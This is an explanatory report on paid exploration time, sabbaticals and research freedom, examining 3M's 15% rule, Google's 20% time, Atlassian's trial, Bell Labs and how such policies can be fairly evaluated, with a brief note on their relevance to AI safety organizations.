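# Protected exploration time and sabbaticals in research organizations

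## The forms exploration time takes and how its effects can be judged

Exploration time is paid working time in which researchers choose their own questions. They spend the rest of their hours on assigned work, meaning projects the organization has chosen. Manufacturers, software companies, universities and research charities have all reserved exploration time for at least some of their staff.

The loss of labour from exploration time is easy to see in a small organization. Suppose it employs 20 researchers and already has more assigned work than they can finish. If it frees a fifth of everyone's week, it gives up the labour of four full-time people, and projects that someone is waiting for finish late. Like any other research organization, AI safety organizations, which study how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, need a reason to leave that time unassigned.

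### Four ways to reserve the time

The oldest schemes and the best-known ones differ considerably in how much freedom they give. They also differ in whether the time is protected, which here means a manager cannot take it back for assigned work without breaking a stated rule.

A weekly quota reserves a fixed share of each week for exploration. The manufacturer 3M allows 15% for projects that staff choose "in support of our business objectives", and Google's *Founders' IPO Letter* of 2004 encouraged employees to spend 20% on whatever they thought would most benefit the company. These shares are six and eight hours of a 40-hour week, so nobody gets more than a day at a stretch. The protection is also weak, because a manager could fill the whole week with assigned work without breaking a rule in either statement. 3M expects employees to coordinate with their manager so that daily duties still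 get done, and Google's founders described the 20% as coming "in addition to" regular projects.

Other companies give broad freedom to a selected few. IBM has named Fellows since 1963, and Tech Monitor reported that the five who joined in 1990 got at least five years to pursue any technical project related to IBM's business. IBM (2026) counts only 341 Fellows in the programme's history, 74 of them active in March 2026. Meyerson (2017), who had been a Fellow for 25 years, writes in *The Innovative Impact of IBM Fellows* that the company expects Fellows to see their inventions through to market and to respond when colleagues ask for help. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, had a larger group with this kind of freedom. Gilliam, in *How did places like Bell Labs know how to ask the right questions?*, reports that basic researchers with no assigned projects made up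 7% to 18% of its staff.

A sabbatical is a leave of months, usually paid and earned by years of service. Under the University of California terms summarized in UCLA's *Synopsis of Academic Personnel Manual Section 740*, nine quarters of service (three academic years) earn one quarter of leave on full salary. UC Santa Barbara's *Sabbatical Leave (APM 740)* still applied this ratio in its April 2026 revision. Under the same terms, a professor can take a whole academic year off after six years at about two-thirds pay, or after nine years at full pay. Leave on full pay therefore takes up one quarter in every ten, which is a smaller share of working time than 3M's 15% but is taken in one continuous block.

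The university asks for more in return than the companies do. Applicants for leave must give the history of the project, from its start to its projected completion date. Within 90 days of returning, they must submit a report comparing their expected and actual results, which goes into the file for their next promotion. They must then work at the university for at least as long as they were away, or repay the salary. The university also normally grants leave only when the absence will not disrupt teaching. The application is easier for a professor with a half-built project than for one who wants to spend six months finding out whether a strange idea is worth anything, because the new idea has no history to describe.

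Formal terms elsewhere are similar but often applied more loosely. *Summary of Research on Sabbatical Leaves* (Goltz and Sotirin, 2018) describes a comparison of seven universities, most of which offered one semester at full salary or two at 50–60%, with eligibility after six years. All seven required a report afterwards, but chairs and deans rarely scrutinized it.

Person-based funding goes furthest in protecting exploration, because the funder supports researchers for years and lets them choose their projects. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American funder of biomedical research, calls its approach "people, not projects". It appoints established scientists for seven-year terms, which it can renew indefinitely after a successful review. The scientists keep their laboratories at their own universities, and the institute pays their salary, benefits and research budget.

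| Form | Who chooses the question | Longest unbroken stretch | Who pays | What the payer expects back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly quota (3M, Google) | The employee, with the company's business in mind | About a day | The employer | Finished assigned work, and ideas the business can use |
| Broad freedom for selected staff (IBM Fellows) | The researcher, within the company's business | Five years or more | The employer | Inventions that reach the market, and help for colleagues who ask |
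| Sabbatical (UCLA) | The professor, in an application that a dean approves | One quarter to one year | The university, at full or partial salary | A report within 90 days, and an equal period of service |
| Person-based funding (HHMI) | The researcher | Seven years, renewable | An outside funder | A record that passes review |

Released time and exploration blocks fall between the weekly quota and the sabbatical. Released time is hours freed from teaching or other duties for research. An exploration block is an unbroken period of days or weeks spent exploring full time, after which the person returns to assigned work. A block is less regular than a weekly quota but allows more concentration, and it does not require the years of waiting that a sabbatical does.

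All these arrangements use slack, meaning time or money beyond what current commitments need. The organization with 20 researchers and an overfull project list has no slack, so it would have to create some by turning projects down.

### Why assigned work tends to win

The standard account of why organizations seldom protect time for exploration comes from James March, an organization theorist at Stanford. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), March divided what organizations do into exploration (search, experimentation, play and discovery) and exploitation (refinement, production, efficiency and execution), which compete for the same people and money. An organization that only explores pays for its experiments without getting good at anything, while one that only exploits settles into an adequate way of working and never finds a better one.

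March thought the second danger was more likely because of how organizations learn. Exploitation produces results soon and fairly reliably, and the people who did the work can see them. The results of exploration are less certain, take longer, and often appear in another part of the organization. People who learn from results therefore get faster and clearer evidence for exploitation than for exploration. Practice at an activity also makes success more likely, and success encourages more practice, so an organization can eventually become so skilled at an inferior method that a superior one looks worse when first tried.

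In the organization of 20, a manager would weigh a report due on Friday against a researcher's hunch and choose the report. If that happens fifty weeks in a row, exploration has stopped, although nobody decided to stop it. This is the best argument for protecting the time by rule instead of leaving it to each manager's judgment, since each decision may well be reasonable on its own.

March supported the argument with two small models. The first simulates an organization of 50 people who hold beliefs about 30 features of the world. Members adjust their beliefs toward a shared code of accepted beliefs, and the code adjusts toward the beliefs of members who are more accurate than it is. Once everyone agrees, learning stops, whether or not the shared beliefs are true. The final beliefs were more accurate when members adopted the code slowly, because the code could improve only while some members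 still disagreed with it. March then gave each feature of the world a 2% chance of flipping in every period. With a fixed membership, the code's accuracy rose at first, then fell to the level of chance. When each member had a 10% chance per period of being replaced by a newcomer, the code stayed moderately accurate, even though newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced.

The second model concerns competition for first place. Against a single rival, only an organization's average performance matters. As the number of rivals grows, the spread of its results matters more, and with very many rivals the average hardly matters. Exploration widens the spread, so it suits fields where one outstanding result outweighs many respectable ones much better than fields where the main aim is to avoid a bad failure.

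These are simulations, and the exploration in them comes from slow learners and staff turnover, not from protected time. March also declined to say how much exploration is right, and called the calculation of an optimum far from trivial. Exploration in March's sense also differs from exploration time. A manager can assign a team to a speculative project, which is exploration without free choice. A researcher with a free day can spend it polishing an existing product, and Google's founders remarked in their letter that most employees drift towards incremental improvements. Reserving hours makes exploration possible, but evaluators still have to check whether it happens.

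### What the time is supposed to do

People who recommend exploration time tend not to distinguish between three benefits: new ideas, recovery from strain, and an advantage in attracting and keeping staff. 3M's publicity includes all three. One page credits 15% time with products including an optical film and an abrasive grain. 3M's *How to enable innovation in the workplace* opens with hobbies and passion projects as a way to recharge. Its careers pages list 15% time among five reasons employees love working there.

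Exploration time may produce valuable ideas, relieve strain, or help with recruitment and retention. It may have any of these effects without the others, and each calls for a different measurement. An idea's value can take years to become clear, and someone other than its author should judge it. Surveys can detect strain within weeks, but they must be repeated some months after the person returns to show whether the relief lasted. To judge recruitment and retention, an organization would look at applications, accepted offers and resignations.

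The distinction also matters for budgets, because rest and retention have cheaper substitutes. An ordinary holiday gives exhausted researchers rest, and a raise might keep those who are leaving for richer employers at less than the cost of a fifth of their week. Only the claim about new ideas depends on researchers choosing their own questions at work.

Goltz and Sotirin report gains in well-being among professors on sabbatical, but inconsistent evidence that leave raises research output or improves teaching. Universities also disagree about the purpose of sabbaticals, so a leave that improves a professor's well-being but leads to no publications may count as a success by one standard and a failure by another. In an analysis of rules at 75 colleges and universities that Goltz and Sotirin summarize, several institutions cited renewal as a purpose, while others expressly forbade using the leave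 to rest. Harvard introduced sabbaticals in 1880 as a recruitment incentive.

### What a fair test needs

Suppose the 20 researchers get their free day, and two years later one of them publishes a celebrated result that began as a free-day project. The director can't tell from this alone whether the policy made the difference, because the researcher might have found the result anyway, during assigned work or in their own time. To find out, the director needs to compare the group with similar researchers who did not get the free day over the same period.

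Comparable groups with and without this freedom are hard to find because organizations seldom grant it at random. IBM picks its Fellows for outstanding achievement. Universities award sabbaticals more to reward past performance than to help people develop, according to the national faculty surveys that Goltz and Sotirin cite. If the people given freedom later do better than their colleagues, the selection alone could explain it. A lottery would solve this problem because the two groups would differ only by chance, but few employers are willing to use one.

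Where no one has run a lottery, researchers may be able to use a natural experiment, which compares people who did and did not get something because of an outside event or rule. Science News' *Methods of getting results from real-world experiments win 2021 economics Nobel* (2021) credits that year's three economics laureates with developing the method in the 1990s. Quartz's *Unintended experiments win three Americans the 2021 Economics Nobel* (2021) describes how an economist could study the effects of pandemic school closures by comparing children born on 31 December, who started school in 2019, with those born on 1 January, who started a year later. The two groups should otherwise be alike, since their birthdays are only a day apart. A funder that supports every applicant above a certain score makes a similar comparison possible between those just above the cutoff and those just below it.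 The result holds for people near the cutoff but may not apply to the strongest applicants, who score far above it. Rules that people can anticipate provide even weaker evidence. Professors, for example, know years ahead when their sabbatical is due and can save up projects for it.

A fair test must also count failures. Survivorship bias is the error of judging a practice by its remembered successes when its failures went unrecorded. Krakovsky (2004) explains it through the work of Jerker Denrell, then at Stanford's business school, who illustrated it by telling students that all successful executives brush their teeth. Denrell argued that risky strategies tend to end very well or very badly while cautious ones end in the middle, so anyone who studies only the winners will conclude that risk leads to success.

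In a hypothetical group of 100 laboratories that give free time, 20 produce something famous, 20 close and 60 do ordinary work. In another group of 100 that give none, all do ordinary work. If each closure loses as much money as a famous product earns, the two groups do equally well on average. But a historian who visits the 20 famous laboratories will find free time in all of them, and cannot visit the 20 that closed. Something similar happens within a single company. There is a list of products from 3M's 15% time but no matching list of projects that came to nothing. Google's founders named two successes and conceded that most risky projects fizzle, but gave no figure.

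Enthusiasts most often leave out the last item, the value of the assigned work given up. In an organization of 20 researchers, a 20% quota takes four researcher-years from assigned work every year, and a 15% quota takes three. Those years are probably worth less than average, because a sensible manager will drop the least useful projects first. They are still worth something, though, and a study that counts only what people made in their exploration time treats that value as zero. But if researchers finish all their assigned work and explore in the evenings, the organization has given up nothing, and the study has measured the effect of longer hours.

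How much researchers give up by exploring also depends on how much time is left before AI reaches a given level of ability. A person's estimate of that time is called an AI timeline. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for example, uses the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A short timeline makes it harder to decide whether to explore, because exploration takes a long time to produce results. A safety researcher who expects AI to reach such a point within two years may doubt that a new line of work will produce anything useful before then.

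## What company records show about 3M and Google

The weekly quota owes most of its reputation to 3M and Google. Outsiders know the two schemes mainly from company histories, interviews with inventors and remarks by executives. These accounts help explain how particular products came about but contain very few figures for hours spent or projects abandoned. The software company Atlassian did publish such figures after a year's trial, and its staff had used only a small fraction of the time set aside for them.

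### The fifteen-percent rule

When Richard Drew joined 3M in 1921, the company made sandpaper. Drew took samples to car-painting shops for testing and saw the painters struggling with the two-tone finishes then in fashion. The tape they used to cover one colour while spraying the other either leaked or pulled the paint off. Drew promised them a better tape without knowing how to make one. According to 3M's company history, *A Century of Innovation* (2002), he experimented for some weeks before William McKnight, who ran the company, ordered him to drop the tape and go back to improving sandpaper. Drew kept working on the tape anyway, and 3M began selling masking tape in 1925.

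Les Krogh, a later head of research at 3M, is among those who trace the fifteen-percent rule to this act of disobedience. After the tape succeeded, McKnight and Richard Carlton, who directed the company's research, accepted that technical staff could disagree with management and try things on their own. McKnight made this a general principle, arguing in 1944 that a growing business had to delegate and that delegating took tolerance, because good people would want to do their jobs in their own way.

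The rule was meant for technical employees. According to Tuck School of Business' *3M Corporation* (2002), a teaching case for management students, they did not have to tell a manager what their project was. This gave them freedom in choosing a question, but it also meant that nobody could count the hours spent on projects that managers had not been told about.

The hours had much less protection. The company history describes 15% time as the equivalent of two daily coffee breaks plus lunch, which is about right, since 15% of an eight-hour day is 72 minutes. When visitors from other large companies asked Krogh how 3M could allow this and still meet its deadlines, Krogh answered that people would take their 15% on Saturdays or Sundays if they had to. Roger Appeldorn, another 3M scientist, remembered a staff meeting at which someone asked for permission to pursue an idea unrelated to their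 current business. The vice-president for research replied that the laboratory and its equipment were available to use "on your own time", which, taken literally, meant that the company provided no working hours for such projects.

Managers could also object. After playing with an old fishing reel, 3M engineer Bob Vytlacil thought of a better way to slit tape during manufacture. His boss told him to turn to more promising assignments or lose his job. Vytlacil persisted, and 3M eventually gave him its highest engineering award. The company history presents this as an example of perseverance, but it also shows that his time was not protected, and a more cautious engineer would probably have stopped.

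An inventor whose project outgrew a few hours a week had to find a sponsor to fund it. Vytlacil collected contributions from six divisions that might use his machine and named the prototype CAMITE after their initials. From the 1980s, 3M also offered Genesis grants for research that had not yet qualified for an ordinary budget. Applicants had to write a proposal and win the support of their laboratory's management. Heads of business units had a reason to look for new products, because a separate rule required 30% of each unit's revenue to come from products introduced in the last four years, and their bonuses depended on it.

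These arrangements make the 15% rule hard to evaluate by itself. A company that copied the rule without the grants or the bonuses might leave out what mattered most at 3M.

### Did the rule produce 3M's famous products?

The rule grew out of the development of masking tape, so the tape can't be a product of the rule. The sources also disagree about how much resistance Drew met. According to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Scotch Tape*, Drew presented the idea to supervisors, who then let him use a laboratory. According to Priceonomics, a less reliable source, he worked on it in his own time and bought a coating machine in parts, through a series of $99 orders that stayed under his $100 spending limit. Both accounts could be partly true if the permission came first and the order to stop came later. In either case, Drew had no quota of exploration time, so the tape is better evidence that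 a stubborn employee can develop a product without one.

By the 1940s the tape business had become too orderly for Drew, and McKnight encouraged him to hire a few colleagues and go back to inventing. They became the Products Fabrication Laboratory, a small group of people who had not fitted in elsewhere at 3M. Its members chose their own problems and worked on them full time, an arrangement closer to an IBM fellowship than to a weekly quota. Art Fry, a 3M scientist, credited the group with technologies behind 20% of the company's sales in 2000.

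Priceonomics lists reflective sheeting, surgical tape, foam tape, decorative ribbon, face masks and respirators as results of the 15% rule. The company history attributes the same products to Drew's laboratory. Its account of the ribbon is especially hard to reconcile with 15% time, because management gave the inventor, Al Boese, three years to improve a version that was losing money, and then three more months when he still had not succeeded. Management was patiently funding a project it already knew about. Popular accounts seem to use "15% time" for every kind of freedom at 3M.

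The Post-it Note has a better claim, but only for part of its history. The dates below come mostly from the Minnesota Historical Society's *Post-it Notes*.

| Date | Step | Kind of time |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Spencer Silver makes an adhesive that sticks lightly and peels off | Assigned research |
| 1968–1973 | Silver shows it to colleagues, who find no use for it | Unclear |
| 1973 | Art Fry thinks of using it for a bookmark | His own time, at church |
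| After 1973 | Fry works on technical and manufacturing problems | 15% time, with extra time and money from his boss |
| After 1973 | Henry Courtney and Roger Merrill make the adhesive stay on the note | Work by members of the research team |
| 1977 | 3M tests the product in several cities, with mixed results | Assigned work |
| 1978 | 3M gives out free samples in Boise, Idaho | Assigned work |
| 1980 | 3M sells the notes nationally | Assigned work |

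In 3M's *History Timeline*, Silver says it was "part of my job as a researcher to develop new adhesives". The company wanted stronger adhesives, and he happened to make a weak one. Fry knew about it from a seminar Silver gave. Fry was annoyed that scraps of paper kept falling out of his hymnal, and he ordered a sample at work the next day.

Fry then used his 15% time to work out how to make the notes. The adhesive tended to come off on whatever the note touched, and 3M had no equipment that could coat paper precisely enough. These months are the best evidence in the story that the 15% rule helped, because the project had no budget and the adhesive had gone unused for five years. But his boss, Bob Molenda, was already helping him find time and money, so Fry might have got through this stage without the rule.

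3M also nearly dropped the finished product when the first test markets went badly. Joe Ramey, a new division vice-president, travelled to one of the test cities and found that people wanted the notes only after trying them. He skipped the usual approval process and asked the chief executive to pay for free samples in Boise, where about 90% of the people who tried the notes said they would buy them. Without an executive willing to do this, Fry's 15% time would have produced only prototypes.

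A tape-slitting machine created by another engineer, Len Volin, is a less famous but clearer success. It slit tape as the factory made it, so the tape didn't have to be stored in large rolls and cut later. The company history says explicitly that Volin created the machine with his 15% time. 3M went on to use seven of them around the world, and Volin estimated that each saved about $1 million a year. But his department had little laboratory space, so he built the first working prototype in the hallway of a house he was building for himself, using his own vacuum cleaner. Evidently, he did some of the "15% time" work outside working hours.

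Optical film, which 3M's publicity also credits to the rule, had several origins. A central laboratory first studied films of many layers as a cheap backing for tape. At an internal science fair, two researchers from different parts of the company later discussed whether such a film could polarize light by reflecting it. They and a third colleague won two Genesis grants, and several groups within 3M paid for further development. Free time may have helped the researchers get started, but the fair brought them together and competitive grants paid for much of the later work.

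### Six Sigma at 3M

In December 2000, 3M named James McNerney of General Electric as its first chief executive from outside the company. McNerney introduced Six Sigma, a set of methods for reducing defects by measuring a process closely and removing variation from it. *At 3M, A Struggle Between Efficiency And Creativity* (Hindo, 2007) describes what happened when 3M applied these methods to its laboratories as well as its factories.

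Researchers used to wide latitude now had to take their projects through formal reviews. Steven Boyd, who had worked at 3M for 32 years, said that after a couple of months on a project he had to fill in a "red book" with scores of pages of charts and tables on topics such as market size and manufacturing. Such information is hard to provide for an idea at a very early stage. Boyd and other former employees said that predictable, incremental work took precedence over more speculative research. Larry Wendling, who directed research at 3M, said some laboratory staff were inventing Six Sigma projects just to meet their quota.

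3M had long prided itself on getting at least a third of its sales from products released in the previous five years. By 2007 the share had fallen to a quarter. George Buckley, by then chief executive, freed research scientists from the Six Sigma targets and raised the research and development budget by 20%, to $1.5 billion.

The figures alone don't establish that cutting exploration caused the drop from a third to a quarter.

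McNerney changed many things at once. He cut 8,000 jobs, about 11% of the workforce, reduced capital spending by 22% in his first full year, and held research and development spending at just over $1 billion a year from 2001 to 2005. Any of these decisions could have reduced the number of new products. Hindo does not report that McNerney withdrew the 15% rule, and gives no figures for how much people used it before or after these changes.

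The timing also makes McNerney's effect hard to judge. The Post-it Note took twelve years to get from Silver's adhesive to national sale. If other products took even half as long, work on many of those counted as new in 2007 had begun before McNerney arrived, as had work on many that should have existed by then but didn't. The reviews could still have done damage quickly by stopping projects that were close to launch. The efficiency drive also helped raise 3M's operating margins from 17% in 2001 to 23% in 2005, while profits grew by an average of 22% a year.

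Hindo also summarizes a study by Mary Benner and Michael Tushman of patents granted to paint and photography companies over 20 years, before and after a drive to improve quality. Afterwards, patents based mainly on earlier work made up a much larger share of the total. March's theory would predict this, since efficiency methods reward work whose results are easy to measure. The study is about efficiency programmes, though, and a company can run one in its factories without applying it to its researchers, which is roughly what Buckley decided to do.

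### Google's 20% time

Google's founders told prospective shareholders in 2004 that many of the company's significant advances had come from 20% time. They gave two examples, Google News and AdSense for content, which places advertisements on other people's web pages based on the pages' content. They did not cite Gmail as an example, although it later became the standard one.

Google had encouraged that belief. In a press release of 1 April 2004, reproduced by Business Insider, Google said an engineer had thought Gmail might make a good "20 percent time" project. Eric Schmidt, who was Google's chief executive when Gmail launched, and Rosenberg tell the same story in *How Google Works*.

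Paul Buchheit, the engineer in question, remembers it differently. Time's *How Gmail Happened* quotes him in 2014 as saying that the work was "an official charge" from the beginning. In a 2023 interview on the podcast The Social Radars, he again called Gmail "an assigned project". In the summer of 2001 Larry Page, one of the founders, had grown impatient and removed the engineering managers so that engineers would answer for projects directly. Page and the head of engineering then met with Buchheit and asked him to build some kind of email product. Buchheit is the better witness because he was at the meeting, his account stayed the same for nine years, and inventors have more reason to exaggerate their independence than to deny it.

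The origin of AdSense is harder to classify. Buchheit wrote the first version to put relevant advertisements beside people's email, and colleagues pointed out that it would work on the rest of the web. He calls it "a side project of Gmail". Livingston (2007), in *Paul Buchheit*, describes the prototype as part of Buchheit's work on Gmail, while Google's founders counted it as 20% time. These descriptions may all refer to the same work, in which an engineer on an assigned project tried out an idea that nobody had asked for.

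Google's "did you mean" feature, which suggests corrections to misspelled searches, began in much the same way. In one of his first assignments at Google, Buchheit was building a search engine for products and noticed that he and most of the users were bad at spelling, so he added a crude spelling corrector. Noam Shazeer later replaced it with a far better one in his first two weeks at Google. Neither engineer needed a reserved day for this work, although Google gave engineers plenty of room within their assignments.

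Buchheit has also suggested that he helped inspire the policy by creating a few things on the side. "I think I may have something to do with 20 percent projects," he said in an interview that *The 20% Doctrine* quotes. If so, Google's history resembles 3M's. A productive employee worked on unassigned ideas, the ideas succeeded, and the company then made a policy of it. Those early successes would then predate the policy, so they could not be results of it.

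Some products have a more direct link to 20% time. The main evidence linking Google News to it is the founders' word. PhoneArena's *Google says 20% time is going strong, and Google Now is proof* reports that an engineer on Google Now, an early digital assistant, said it started as a 20% project. Schmidt and Rosenberg describe an employee who used 20% time to build a camera tricycle after returning from Barcelona, where the alleys were too narrow for Google's camera cars.

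Marissa Mayer, then a Google vice-president, made a much larger claim in 2006: half of the products Google launched in the second half of 2005 had started in 20% time. A product that starts as a few days' tinkering may need years of assigned work from a whole team, and Mayer's figure doesn't separate that work from the tinkering. Later, as head of Yahoo, Mayer said that Google's 20% time was really "120% time", which people worked on top of their regular jobs. If this was generally true, longer hours account for at least some of what Google gained.

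Laszlo Bock, who ran Google's personnel department, wrote in his 2015 book *Work Rules!* that use of the scheme was about 10%. This could mean a tenth of the staff or a tenth of the available time, but either way most of the allowance went unused.

Quartz had already reported in August 2013 that the scheme was "as good as dead", according to InfoQ's *How Googlers Use Their 20% Time* (2013). Anonymous employees said that engineers now needed a manager's approval in advance. 9to5Google reports that approval was hard to get because the company closely monitored the productivity of managers' teams. Letting an engineer spend a fifth of their time on other projects would reduce the output a manager could show.

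A Google spokesperson replied that 20% time was "alive and well", according to Quartz's *20% time is officially alive and well, says Google*. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Matt Cutts Defends Google's 20% Time* (2013) includes comments from Cutts, a Google manager, who said the projects usually led to either a good launch or new skills for the people who worked on them. Both sides could be right, because a policy can remain in force, and work well under a manager like Cutts, while engineers on other teams have almost no chance of using it.

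Besides needing approval, Google employees had career concerns about using 20% time. Aceso Under Glass' *A Quick Look At 20% Time* (2022), a blogger's review of the practice, found that employees often complained on social media that only a fool would use the time if they wanted a promotion or a raise. Fortune (2016) reported that Google was planning an internal incubator, Area 120, where employees could apply to work on their own ideas full time. They would no longer have to fit a project around their job, but only if two vice-presidents accepted their pitch.

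Bock's figure is more than a decade old. Use of exploration time depends heavily on individual managers and promotion committees, so it could have risen or fallen considerably since then without any change in the official policy.

### Atlassian's count

When Atlassian announced a trial modeled on Google's 20% time in 2008, it said it had found it "extremely difficult to get any hard facts" about how Google's version worked. Atlassian did not know whether Google tracked the time, who could stop a project, or how it judged success. So Atlassian budgeted $1 million to give more than 70 engineers 20% time for six months, and promised to publish the results.

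The engineers were slow to start. After ten weeks, the employee reporting on the trial for Atlassian (2008) doubted that anyone had used more than half of their allotment. Most teams had needed about a month before they could spare anyone at all. The company let the trial run for a full year and then Atlassian published these totals:

| Measure | Total after one year |
|---|---|
| People who took part | 34 |
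| Projects started | 48 |
| Projects still in progress | 25 |
| Projects adopted into products | 16 |
| Projects retired | 7 |
| Days of work recorded | 248 |
| Share of developers' time | 1.1% |

On these figures, the average project took about five days, and the average participant spent about seven days on projects in the year. Not everyone kept records, and Atlassian thought the true total could be two or three times as high. Even then, developers would have used only about a sixth of their 20%.

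The scheme therefore cost much less than planned. Atlassian's budget works out at roughly $140,000 per engineer per year, so the recorded days cost about $150,000 over the twelve months, compared with around $2 million for the full quota.

A third of the projects had made it into products, and more might have followed from the 25 still in progress. Art Fry told Hindo that 3M needed 5,000 to 6,000 raw ideas to find one successful business, a much lower success rate, but he was counting whole businesses, while Atlassian's projects were mostly improvements to software it already sold. Adopted projects typically used only one to five days of 20% time, because once a developer had shown that a feature could work, a product manager usually took it over and the regular team built it. The $150,000 does not include that later work.

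Atlassian hoped to judge the trial by whether it gave customers more value than the same time spent normally. The published totals aren't enough to tell, because they include neither a value for the 16 features nor a comparison with what the 34 developers would otherwise have done. Atlassian did publish the number of projects and an approximate cost, which is more than 3M or Google offered.

Developers in the trial said in a survey that scheduling was by far the biggest obstacle to using the time. Atlassian released new software often, and there was always another feature to finish or bug to fix. Developers held back because their colleagues would have to pick up the work, and because they did not want to look privileged. Team leaders were generally not to blame, so a rule that stops managers from reclaiming the time would not have helped much unless someone also reduced the assigned work.

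One remedy is for team members to take their exploration time together. During the trial, a few teams tried a "20% week" between releases. Reactions were mixed, since some people disliked having to be inventive on schedule. Atlassian (2012) later described an innovation week at the start of each release, in which a whole team took its 20% time as a block instead of a weekly quota. With this arrangement, nobody leaves extra work for a colleague, and it is easier to form a group. However, developers had somewhat less freedom, because a product manager first explained which areas mattered and each participant had to say how the project would help the company.

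Atlassian kept 20% time after the trial but struggled to decide how closely to monitor it. Its rules said that a project needed the support of three uninvolved developers after five days and a founder's approval after ten. Enforcing these limits would have meant recording the time spent on each project. One developer objected that people would then choose safer projects to avoid having false starts next to their names. Atlassian eventually tracked only the total time and trusted developers to get the approvals themselves. The objection matters to anyone who wants better evidence, because counting failures may discourage people from taking risks.

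### What a list of successes can show

The histories of 3M and Google show that people with some freedom to choose their work have made valuable things. Volin's machine and Fry's months on the Post-it Note are reasonably good examples. The histories also show how much a new idea depends on what happens after the free time ends, when someone has to pay for equipment or persuade a sceptical division to sell the product.

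These records can't show what the time yields on average. Suppose a company has 5,000 researchers and gets one famous product per decade from its 15% rule. That product would have taken 7,500 researcher-years if the researchers used the full 15% of their hours, but only 500 if they used 1%. The company would tell the same story in either case, and survivorship bias would hide most of the failures. Atlassian's count suggests that actual use can be much closer to 1%, and Aceso Under Glass likewise put the usual use of 20% time at under 5% of employees' hours.

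Defenders of these schemes reply that the freedom to explore matters more than the hours spent. Bock wrote that the idea of 20% time mattered more than the reality. 3M's history quotes the newspaper columnist Dale Dauten, who said the 15% rule was not a rule but "permission." On this view, most employees have nothing they badly want to try in a given week, so they do their assigned work, but anyone who has an idea knows they can pursue it without asking. A healthy scheme would therefore have low average use.

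This is a plausible account of Fry and Volin, who each had a specific problem in mind and took the time they needed. It fits Drew and Vytlacil less well, since both carried on after their bosses told them to stop. People that determined may not need permission. Their less stubborn colleagues, who would obey the order, do need it, but company histories contain little about them. Employees also have to believe they have permission, and the Google employees who expected that using it would hurt their chances at their next promotion did not.

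If the defenders are right, an employer doesn't need to set aside a fifth of the week. It could let staff start small projects without approval, give them access to equipment, and keep some money for ideas that look promising, much as 3M did. If 20 researchers used this freedom at the rate Atlassian recorded, they would spend a total of about 50 working days a year on their projects, or roughly a fifth of one person's time. But the longest project in Atlassian's trial took 18 days. This approach suits ideas that someone can test in a week or two, and is much less useful to a researcher who needs three uninterrupted months to find out whether a question is worth asking.

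## What Bell Labs staff and surveys of scientists report about research freedom

Bell Labs gave some of its scientists years to follow a question, and it produced the transistor, information theory and two of the earliest communications satellites, so people who want more freedom for researchers often cite it. But its staff described a good deal of steering. Surveys of scientists elsewhere help check their impressions, though it is hard to tell from a survey whether freedom leads to good work or results from it.

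### Who was free at Bell Labs

*The Link Between Science and Invention* (Nelson, 1962), an economist's study of how Bell came to invent the transistor, put the staff at about 11,000. A third were professional scientists and engineers, most of whom developed equipment for the telephone system or the military. The research department had about 500 people, which was 15% of the professionals but less than 5% of all employees, so Gilliam's estimate of 7% to 18% for basic researchers probably depends on who is counted as staff.

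James Fisk, president of Bell Labs when Nelson wrote, estimated that of a thousand scientific problems, about a hundred would be interesting and only one or two would be truly rewarding to both science and the company. He wanted scientists to find those one or two themselves. Management seldom told them what to study, but it had other ways to influence their choice.

Bell Labs influenced what its scientists studied mainly through hiring. It employed no geneticists and few organic chemists, so a physicist who became curious about heredity would have had no colleagues to discuss it with. When a field looked promising for communications, Bell hired more people who already worked in it.

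Scientists sometimes lost interest in the field they were hired for. According to Nelson, Bell avoided pressing them to stay in it, partly because pressure would have put off the best recruits and partly because letting someone try a new field was the surest way to find out whether it was useful. If the work turned out well, colleagues joined in and Bell recruited from outside. If it did not interest the laboratories, management would eventually ask the scientist "to return to the fold, or leave", though nobody had settled how long to wait before doing so.

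This freedom was therefore unprotected, and depended on custom and managers' patience. Nelson names Karl Jansky, who had discovered radio waves from the Milky Way, among the eminent people Bell asked to change their line of research. Decades later, two other Bell scientists, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, won a Nobel Prize for measuring radio noise from the sky. Bell saved money on dead ends by redirecting people's research, but it may also have missed some discoveries.

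The free researchers were also expected to help their colleagues. Gilliam describes a firm rule that nobody could refuse a request for help from the applied staff or from another researcher. In Nelson's weaker version, people dropped what they were doing to help if the problem seemed interesting and important. Nelson was writing at the time, from laboratory records and conversations with Bell staff, and his account is easier to believe because there were 500 scientists, all busy with their own work. In either version, researchers learned from these requests what the telephone system needed.

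About 10% of Bell's staff were systems engineers, who studied both the new science and the existing telephone network and looked for places where one could improve the other, so Bell did not have to rely on chance conversations to make these connections. They might notice, for example, that the company was spending heavily on repairing wires in certain climates, and take the problem to the metallurgists. Few physicists would have found the need for a new telephone cable covering by following their curiosity, but one executive liked to point out that the plastic covering Bell chemists developed had saved more than the laboratories' whole research budget for the decade in which they developed it.

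Systems engineers also planned the mobile telephone network. In 1966 Dick Frenkiel and Phil Porter took up a 1947 proposal by two Bell engineers to divide the country into hexagonal cells, each with a small antenna. They had to work out how large a cell should be, how to split it when more customers joined, and how to pass a call to the next cell as the caller drove. Frenkiel and Porter were assigned this work, but a third engineer, Joel Engel, joined in his spare time because his own project, a beeper, bored him.

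Mervin Kelly, who ran Bell Labs for much of its best period, used to tell new employees that their salary covered the seven and a half hours a day they spent at work, while raises and promotions depended on the other sixteen and a half. As with Google's "120% time", Bell researchers did their exploratory work partly in the evenings, and accounts of Bell's inventions do not separate those hours from the paid ones.

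### Pierce's complaint about too much freedom

John Pierce joined Bell Labs in 1936 with a new doctorate in electrical engineering and stayed for 35 years, rising to executive director. In *John R. Pierce* (Pierce, 1979), an interview for the California Institute of Technology archives, he recalled that the company told him to research vacuum tubes, about which he knew almost nothing, and then left him largely alone. Nobody explained what others had already tried or what Bell wanted the tubes for. He called this close to "cruel and unusual punishment".

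Pierce found his way by talking to people. William Shockley, who had arrived at about the same time, taught him a good deal, and Pierce gradually learned that the company needed better tubes for its amplifiers. He came to think that for every person who needs more freedom, ten need more help finding their way.

Pierce's ratio is a guess he made at 69 about an experience he had at 26. But he had also managed researchers for years, and Nelson found that by around 1960 Bell gave young and newly hired scientists less freedom than senior ones, so other managers had apparently reached a similar view. Pierce's complaint is a reason to give new researchers a list of open problems and someone to ask, but it applies less to a scientist of 45 who already knows what the field has missed.

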